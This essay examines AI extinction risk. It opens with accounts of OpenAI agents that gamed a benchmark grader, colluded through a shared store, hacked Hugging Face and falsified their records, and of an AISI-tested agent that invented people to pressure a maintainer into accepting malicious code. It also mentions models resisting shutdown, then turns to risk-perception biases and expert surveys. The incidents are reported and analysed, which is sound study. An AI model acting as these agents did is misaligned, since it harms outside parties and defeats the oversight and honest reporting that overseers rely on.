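In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was not part of the test. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

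The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, or "flag", as proof of success. The instructions said that any other method would fail. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the target programs, the intended flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag.

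OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On 8 July some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark, and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the flag without solving the task.

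OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags, but they spent days trying to fool a grader that didn't exist. On 11 July, they got into Hugging Face's systems while searching for clues about the grader. About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began.

METR had AI tools label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. One agent could have several:

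| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The tools classified about 60% of agents as mainly seeking the grader and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the models were looking for answers to the test and didn't know they were hacking. But METR found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

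Ethical concerns occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent declined to join what it described as malicious activity. Another asked the board for permission to email a real researcher from a hacked account, and a third vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. These were exceptions, and the agent that vetoed the email had itself found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human, and none did.

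The agents showed little sign of self-preservation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the other agents. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This is close to the opposite of what one would expect from the alpha-male picture of AI. Training might explain the behavior, though it may look like human loyalty. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

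All this evidence about motives is quite uncertain, partly because an agent's written reasoning may not match what produced its actions. There was also too much of this reasoning for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model, and nearly all the others ran an internal research model. METR says that its AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled it. The finding that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans is therefore less reliable than the counts of messages. METR also did not check the labels in the table in detail.

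### The AI Security Institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident later the same month. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the open internet.

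Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. But the 19 actions weren't independent, since most belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

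According to AISI, the agent did all this to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, a situation similar to the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But in other runs, an agent went out of bounds even when it had what it needed to succeed legitimately, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

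AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agent understood that its targets were real. This matters for judging its motives, because deceiving a maintainer it believes is a character in an exercise is different from knowingly deceiving a real person. If the deception worked, the maintainer would be no better off in either case.

Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's role in the incidents, since AISI sells no models and its report mostly lists its own mistakes.

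### Four explanations

In his Los Angeles Times column, Michael Hiltzik blames the hack on OpenAI rather than its bots, arguing that the company deliberately disabled guardrails that would have prevented it. He quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who dislikes talk of rogue agents that scheme and collude, and thinks "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

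Several sources support this. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that agents were communicating in unexpected ways in May and that they caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. According to METR, OpenAI wiped the agents' messages on 6 July and approved new experiments on 7 July, and agents were messaging each other again by 8 July. AISI admits that it gave its agents open internet access without monitoring built to watch them, and Out-Law notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

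Hiltzik goes slightly beyond the evidence on the guardrails. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this. The larger problem is that negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they broke into another company, which ordinary software doesn't do when left unattended.

Badly specified rewards could fill that gap. If developers reward a model for passing tests, a model that cheats without being caught gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so training strengthens the cheating. The agents' actions fit the goal of getting a passing score very well, though OpenAI describes them as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI called the research model behind most of the attack the "highly-persistent internal model". Persistence makes an agent useful on long, difficult tasks, but it also keeps the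 agent going when it should report that a task is impossible.

Consistent with this explanation, the agents went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but, oddly, did not try to hide their written reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read both. METR tentatively guesses that they learned this difference in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning.

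Another explanation is that the agents were competently pursuing a goal without any human-like drive, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. When Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote about the incident on her blog Planned Obsolescence, a reader suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful ways to do it. This is compatible with the explanation from rewards, which would account for where the goal came from. But the goal-directed explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because METR found that many agents had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and joined in hoping to find something interesting.

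Finally, the systems may have been imitating stories. Their training data includes a great deal of fiction about machines that rebel and hackers who band together. The blackmail scenario resembles the opening of a thriller. In the Hugging Face transcripts, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and another asked a volunteer whether it accepted "permadeath", a word from video games. The agents certainly borrowed this language, but that doesn't show that their motives came from stories too. Imitation also doesn't easily explain the maths test, where there was hardly any story to imitate and three models still resisted shutdown about nine times out of ten.

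### What would tell them apart

The most useful evidence would come from the training itself. After the attack, METR called for independent investigations into root causes. The Decoder reports that METR wanted them to determine, among other things, whether particular runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward) had strengthened the misbehaviour. Rewards are the likely cause if the cheating was rare before that stage and grew during it, but imitation would be more plausible if a model trained only on human text already behaved this way. METR's own investigation of the attack did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

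Researchers could also change the story while keeping the incentives the same. For instance, they could replace the affair in the blackmail scenario with a dull administrative secret, or present the same choice as a scheduling problem. The model's behaviour should change if it was following a plot, but not if it was pursuing a goal.

Researchers could test for goal-directedness by changing what is useful to an agent. Agents that cheat only as a means should mostly stop when the honest route works, or when somebody tells them that the grader will accept the flag they already have. AISI's runs suggest that some may carry on. Agents that wanted power would keep collecting access after it had stopped being useful to them. METR's account offers a hint against this. The agent that did most to organize the early cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its task. It seemed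 to lose interest in the attack when nobody could find a connection, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

Negligence explains only part of this behaviour, because better instructions will prevent some of it but not all. In the shutdown tests, one clear sentence of instruction prevented the behaviour in most models. The ExploitGym agents also had a clear rule, but they discussed it at length and worked extremely hard to get around it.

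### From a hacked server to extinction

The agents did real harm to Hugging Face, and some of them sought credentials and concealed what they were doing. Yet the clearest motive in the record is a wish to pass a test. If that is right, AI systems can do harm without a drive for dominance. Imitation wouldn't support the projection argument either, since the systems would then have picked up human-like motives. The argument is strongest if negligence explains nearly everything, but that is hard to believe because the ExploitGym agents persisted despite a clear rule.

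Nothing in these incidents refutes Pinker's view that extinction is wildly improbable. The agents' aim was narrow, and killing people would not have served it. Thorstad makes a more general version of this point. Evidence that a model will resist shutdown in some situations doesn't show that it would do so when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals it might have, including any concern for human welfare. This is reassuring only if future models have such goals and give them enough weight, which nobody has established. But those who predict extinction still need to argue that future models will lack these goals or give them too little weight.

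The agents were also much less capable than a takeover would require. By 13 July, after hundreds of them had worked together for days, they had still not found a general way to fool the imaginary grader. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and a large fraction of them stopped at once early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, and OpenAI later deactivated the research model. People could still restrain and switch off these systems once they noticed a problem, so this wasn't loss of control in the full sense. But OpenAI has said that agents went on compromising its own infrastructure until 19 July.

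Most of the concealment targeted automated checks. To take over, a system would have to hide from people who were looking for it, keep running after its developers cut off its computers, and then defeat whoever tried to stop it. AISI's agent tried to deceive people, but a volunteer maintainer turned it down.

Cotra nevertheless calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one we get. Whether she is right depends partly on how much further these agents would have gone if causing more serious harm had helped them pass. METR had wanted investigations to cover that question too, but its agreement with OpenAI didn't include it.

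## Do biases in judging risk inflate the fear or hide the danger?

Someone who reads that AI agents broke into Hugging Face can see it as a preview of catastrophe or as one more computer crime. Psychologists have spent half a century studying why people get such judgements wrong, and both sides of the AI dispute use their findings. Sceptics cite biases that make vivid, unfamiliar dangers seem likelier than they are, while those who fear extinction cite biases that make people overlook huge or unprecedented dangers. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, collected evidence of both kinds of bias for a book on global catastrophes published in 2008. He is now one of the best-known people predicting extinction, but sceptics can also use much of the evidence in his chapter.

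### Dread, films and headlines

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. As Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987), the ratings mostly reflected two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it twentieth because they judged risk mainly by annual deaths.

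An AI takeover would score high on nearly all of these characteristics, so people would probably dread it even if it were very unlikely. Everyday AI, such as a chatbot that helps with homework, is neither unfamiliar nor terrifying. But counting deaths, as the experts did, doesn't help much in judging the risk of a takeover, because the count is zero now and would stay zero until a takeover happened.

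People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various things kill. Participants wrongly thought that homicide killed more people than diabetes, and that accidents killed as many as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that the errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each kind of death.

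Nearly all the examples of AI takeover that come readily to mind are from fiction. Yudkowsky complains that reporters who mention *The Terminator* treat it almost like a historical case. An expert quoted in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* says the stories in the superintelligence books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

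### The trouble with detailed scenarios

Vivid stories also cause a more specific error, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a detail to a story often makes it more convincing, even though it never makes it more probable.

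It affects forecasts too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked students and professional forecasters to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. One group judged each event alone, and another judged the same event with a cause added:

| Event | Who judged it | Event alone | Added cause | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people in North America | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |
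| The US and the Soviet Union break off relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Some psychologists think people given the Linda problem take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". That may explain some of the answers, but it doesn't explain the forecasts well, because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. Training in statistics helps. In one version of the Linda problem, only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error.

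*AI 2027* tells its story in great detail. Each detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Some readers may come away thinking extinction is more likely than they had supposed. They have good reason to change their minds if the story showed them a route to extinction they had overlooked, but not if it just felt real.

But humanity could die out in many other ways, and Yudkowsky argues that people underestimate the chance of an event that any one of several things could cause. Suppose seven independent things each have a 10% chance of going wrong. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%, which is probably higher than most people would guess. The same error makes plans look safer than they are. A plan for controlling superintelligence that needs seven independent things to go right, each with a 90% chance, would work only about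 48% of the time.

This reasoning can overstate the danger if the routes to extinction share a step. Suppose they all require an AI system that people can't switch off, and there is a 5% chance that anybody builds one. Then the total chance of extinction by these routes can't exceed 5%, however many there are. Whether the routes are really separate therefore matters much more than how many somebody can list.

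### Alarm that feeds on itself

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people attend to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is, which he called probability neglect. In one experiment he drew on, by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%.

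In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard argues that if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it outweighs every possible benefit. Since every innovation carries some minute chance of catastrophe, nobody could then rationally do anything new. This is a good objection to anyone who says the probability doesn't matter, but not to Hubinger, who worries because he thinks the probability is above 10%.

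Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described in 1999 how alarm can spread through a society in what they called an availability cascade. People who know little about a risk become alarmed because others are. Their alarm gives the next person another reason to worry, and eventually disagreeing becomes embarrassing. One of their main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on the site of a chemical dump, where they thought public fear in the late 1970s far exceeded the evidence of harm. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues had similarly tried to explain, in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), why risks that technical experts consider minor can cause great public concern.

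The alarm of September 2026 looks somewhat like a cascade. Coxon's thread drew an enormous audience with hardly any new technical evidence, and most of the people it frightened can't have studied alignment. But alarm would also spread suddenly if many people had been privately worried for years and stopped hiding it once somebody else spoke up. Kuran used this idea to explain why communist governments fell suddenly in 1989. Hubinger, at least, already worked on the problem as his job, so he didn't learn about it from Coxon.

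People can also miss a danger because those around them look calm. In an experiment that Yudkowsky recounts, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it. When two other people in the room had secretly been told to ignore the smoke, only 10% reported it. The usual explanation is that everyone looks around for signs of an emergency while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees calm faces. Someone who asks why nobody else is worried about extinction may also be mistaking other people's apparent calm for evidence of safety.

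### Why a thinking machine seems like a menace

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, argues in the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots* that this fear comes from how people think about minds. We expect a ball to move only when something pushes it, but we expect a person to get up from the couch because they want something from the fridge. She thinks that deep down, everybody believes mind and matter are entirely separate.

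A machine that thinks violates this belief, but people keep the belief and credit the machine with an immaterial mind and a will of its own. They find this mixture frightening, and then take their fright as a sign that the machine is a threat. Berent sees the same process in the golem story, which is centuries older than the computer and tells of a clay figure that came to life and rebelled.

Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* traces the fear to evolution instead. Our ancestors had good reason to be wary of strangers' tracks, especially if the strangers seemed numerous or well armed. The essay argues that people now react to AI as they do to aliens and ghosts, which they assume are hostile.

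Both accounts are plausible, but neither offers much direct evidence about AI. Berent's also seems to predict more fear than people show. Many people talk to chatbots every day or own robot vacuum cleaners without expecting them to rebel.

### Too many lives to feel

The biases that hide danger are at least as well documented as those that inflate fear. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. According to Yudkowsky, the most widely accepted explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. People respond only somewhat more to scale when human lives are at stake. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death only quadrupled what people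 would pay to remove it.

David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a similar effect in how people value human lives, which they called psychophysical numbing. In one of their studies, a programme that would save 4,500 refugees seemed less worthwhile when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. If people are this insensitive to large numbers, they may barely notice the difference between a disaster that kills a billion people and one that kills everybody. Yudkowsky adds, from observation rather than experiment, that extinction seems to put people into a different frame of mind, in which those who would never hurt a child will say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

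These findings concern how much people care about a disaster, not how likely they think it is. They might help explain why voters in David Shor's polling ranked AI so low among issues, even though most thought it could threaten humanity's survival. The findings don't show that a sceptic who puts the probability near zero is mistaken.

A lack of precedent can make people misjudge the probability itself. People on flood plains turn down flood insurance even when it is cheap and heavily subsidized, and they seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible one. Dams can make this worse. They stop small floods, so people feel safer and take fewer precautions, and average yearly damage goes up. AI incidents that developers contain could have the same effect if people come to think of a hacked server as roughly the worst thing AI agents can do.

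Still, if something has never happened, that is often a decent reason to think it unlikely. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, makes a similar point in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. He says he can't prove that AI won't drive humans to extinction, but he also can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to wipe us out. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues only that extinction "could happen", but a weaker one to people who describe how AI could cause it, as *AI 2027* does. Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence about a technology this new, and no one would be left to observe an extinction if it happened.

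Money can bias people as well. Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file about a motorcycle accident, assigned one the role of the injured rider and the other the role of the driver he was suing, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When people learned their role before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with only 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing which side they were on had apparently changed how they read the evidence. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's explanation that people ask whether the evidence *allows* them to believe a welcome conclusion, but whether it *compels* them to believe an unwelcome one.

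AI developers with valuable stock have an obvious reason to read the evidence on extinction as reassuring. Ng replies that people also gain from raising alarm. He says it brings individuals speaking fees and nonprofits donations, and that some large companies want licensing rules that would hold back their open-source competitors. Ng himself runs a fund that invests in AI companies. Nearly everyone who knows much about AI stands to gain from one answer or the other, so motives are little help in judging who is right.

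### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A man may fear a dog only because a different dog bit him as a child, but the dog in front of him might still bite. The evolutionary account even lends the fear of AI a little support, since wariness of capable strangers would have evolved because such strangers were often dangerous. It leaves open whether AI is like them in the ways that matter.

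Explaining why people hold a belief can still sometimes lower confidence in it. The philosopher Guy Kahane divides debunking arguments of this kind into two premises. The first is that a certain process explains the belief. The second, which is usually much harder to establish, is that the process doesn't track the truth.

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then you learn that people who study it are alarmed. You believe there is an 80% chance they would be alarmed if the danger were real, and a 20% chance if it weren't. Your 10% should then rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If a psychologist then persuades you that they would be just as likely to be alarmed either way, their alarm is no longer evidence of danger, and your estimate should return to 10%. It shouldn't fall further, because the psychologist has removed a reason to believe in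 the danger without giving you a reason to disbelieve in it.

Debunking therefore works well against a fear that rests on *The Terminator* or on how frightened everybody online seems, but not against a worry that training can produce goals nobody intended, because that argument needs an answer whatever first drew the person to it. The same applies to calm. Debunking works against someone who dismisses extinction because it is unbearable to think about, since they would dismiss it whether or not it was coming.

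Berent accepts that her account doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible. When her Los Angeles Times essay puts doomsday scenarios "nowhere in sight", it relies on facts about machines, such as Siri listing McDonald's restaurants when asked for restaurants that were *not* McDonald's. The Quillette essay likewise called human-like AI unlikely in the next few decades. Such examples are outdated, as today's models handle that sort of request easily, while human psychology has presumably not changed. If the essays are less reassuring now than when they came out, their reassurance must have depended mostly on the facts about machines.

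Yudkowsky warned against arguing from an opponent's psychology until one has shown that the opponent has the facts wrong: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" He thinks the conjunction fallacy is a fairer charge than most, because the critic has to say which details are doubtful, and anyone can check them. He also cites an experiment by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which politically knowledgeable students were more prone to bias, apparently because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked, and a list of biases can be used the same way.

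In a classic study of overconfidence, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and were wrong 43% of the time. Yudkowsky admits that he once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, an estimate he came to regard as "complete gibberish". These errors are a good reason to be suspicious of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and also of anyone who is nearly certain that nothing will go wrong.

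### Do the warnings do harm?

In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But extinction doesn't seem to be their main worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that people rated immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as considerably more likely.

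They mainly wanted to test a common complaint about extinction warnings. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes this view. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee, like the editorial, said exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, though the committee would not rule out catastrophe.

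Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, the existential items raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

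This is good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests treating claims that one AI worry distracts from another as false by default, but the experiments can't support that. They measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. A legislator with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between these concerns.

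The warnings may also be less powerful than either side supposes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction has failed to produce sustained public mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for campaign groups, so they are interested in which messages move people, and an unpersuasive warning can still be true.

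Ng's evidence that alarm does harm is much thinner. He reports in The Batch that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction and didn't want to be part of that. The students were taking courses designed by a company in his fund's portfolio, and he doesn't say how many felt this way or whether any changed their plans. Whether their reluctance was a loss or a reasonable response also depends on whether the fear is baseless.

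Pinker gave weightier examples in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic, citing the imaginary "missile gap" that helped drive the nuclear arms race and the fear of Iraqi weapons that led to the 2003 invasion. Both alarms, though, were about what an enemy had. A warning that China is about to build superintelligence could do damage the same way, by giving Americans a reason to hurry, but a warning that nobody knows how to control superintelligence gives both countries a reason to slow down.

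Ng is probably right that heavy regulation would delay some of AI's benefits, including in medicine. Whether slowing down is worth that delay depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and we can't estimate that likelihood from the psychology of risk.

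## What probability of extinction can be defended, and what would it justify?

Estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, often called "P(doom)", vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero.

These estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives examples. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade.

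Williams's condition matters a great deal because someone who thinks unrestrained AI would be lethal, but who expects governments to restrain it, will give a low overall number. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made this point, adding that nobody can then use the low number as an argument against regulation, since the number is low partly because the forecaster expected regulation.

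### Asking AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. They got 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the researchers varied the rest of the question at random:

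| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction, although newspapers often report them as if they were. A researcher who expected humanity to survive comfortably but with no say in its future could answer 50% without contradiction. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

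The last row is also odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. This resembles the conjunction fallacy and suggests that many respondents were giving a rough impression of the danger.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and 2,052 replied, or about 10%. The analysis kept 1,580 of them. On the general question about future AI advances, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania adds that the 25th percentile was 1% and the 75th was 25%. The answers predate the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation by well over a year, so the alarm of 2026 can't explain the rise.

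AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives fairly good evidence that the 2023 survey's result didn't come from frightened researchers being more likely to reply. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%.

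But if people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same answer as the whole group, their answer is little evidence about the subject. The 2025 survey on why experts disagree found that only 21% of its 111 participants had heard of instrumental convergence. People can be good at machine learning without having studied how an AI system might take over.

Some respondents may also have written 5% to mean "small". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others did. AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so the effect on them is probably much smaller. Still, a method that can give both 5% and one in several million isn't very reliable.

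Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% to a similar question before it began. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The result was 10%, probably because the models had learned from published polls. People read those polls too, so agreement among them may not come from independent thought either.

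### Asking people who forecast well

Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, usually on questions about politics or economics that resolve within a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose leaders included Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams for months. They could win money for explanations that others found persuasive.

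The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Extinction meant a world population below 5,000, so disempowerment alone didn't count. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes the institute's attempt to find out why, through eight weeks of structured discussion between eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The researchers asked both groups to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.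 Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap of about twenty percentage points by only about one.

When asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group gave 40%. So the sceptics accepted that AI could go badly wrong, but they expected change to come more slowly and thought that someone predicting a catastrophe this century should carry the burden of proof. The worried group thought that history was a poor guide to what would happen if people built something more capable than humans.

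The superforecasters' strong record doesn't extend to AI, so it isn't a good reason to side with them. In 2022 their median estimate of the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was 2.3%, against 8.6% for the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. But the institute found little relation between people's accuracy on such short-term questions and their views on extinction, so the result doesn't vindicate the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk either.

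The estimates of AI experts and superforecasters were closer together in 2026 than in 2022. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article gives results from spring 2026 for the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity. The median AI expert put it at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. In 2022, the medians for a similar catastrophe by 2100 were 12% for experts and about 2% for superforecasters. The gap may have narrowed only because the institute asked a different group of experts.

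Hubinger's estimate looks unusual beside these numbers. He put the chance of everybody dying within ten years at more than 10%, while the median expert in 2026 gave a 2% chance of a much smaller disaster within about twenty-four years. He may know things they don't. But it isn't fair to summarize expert opinion as a 10% chance that AI kills us all in the next decade.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones had happened. He considered systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

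| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
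| The disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

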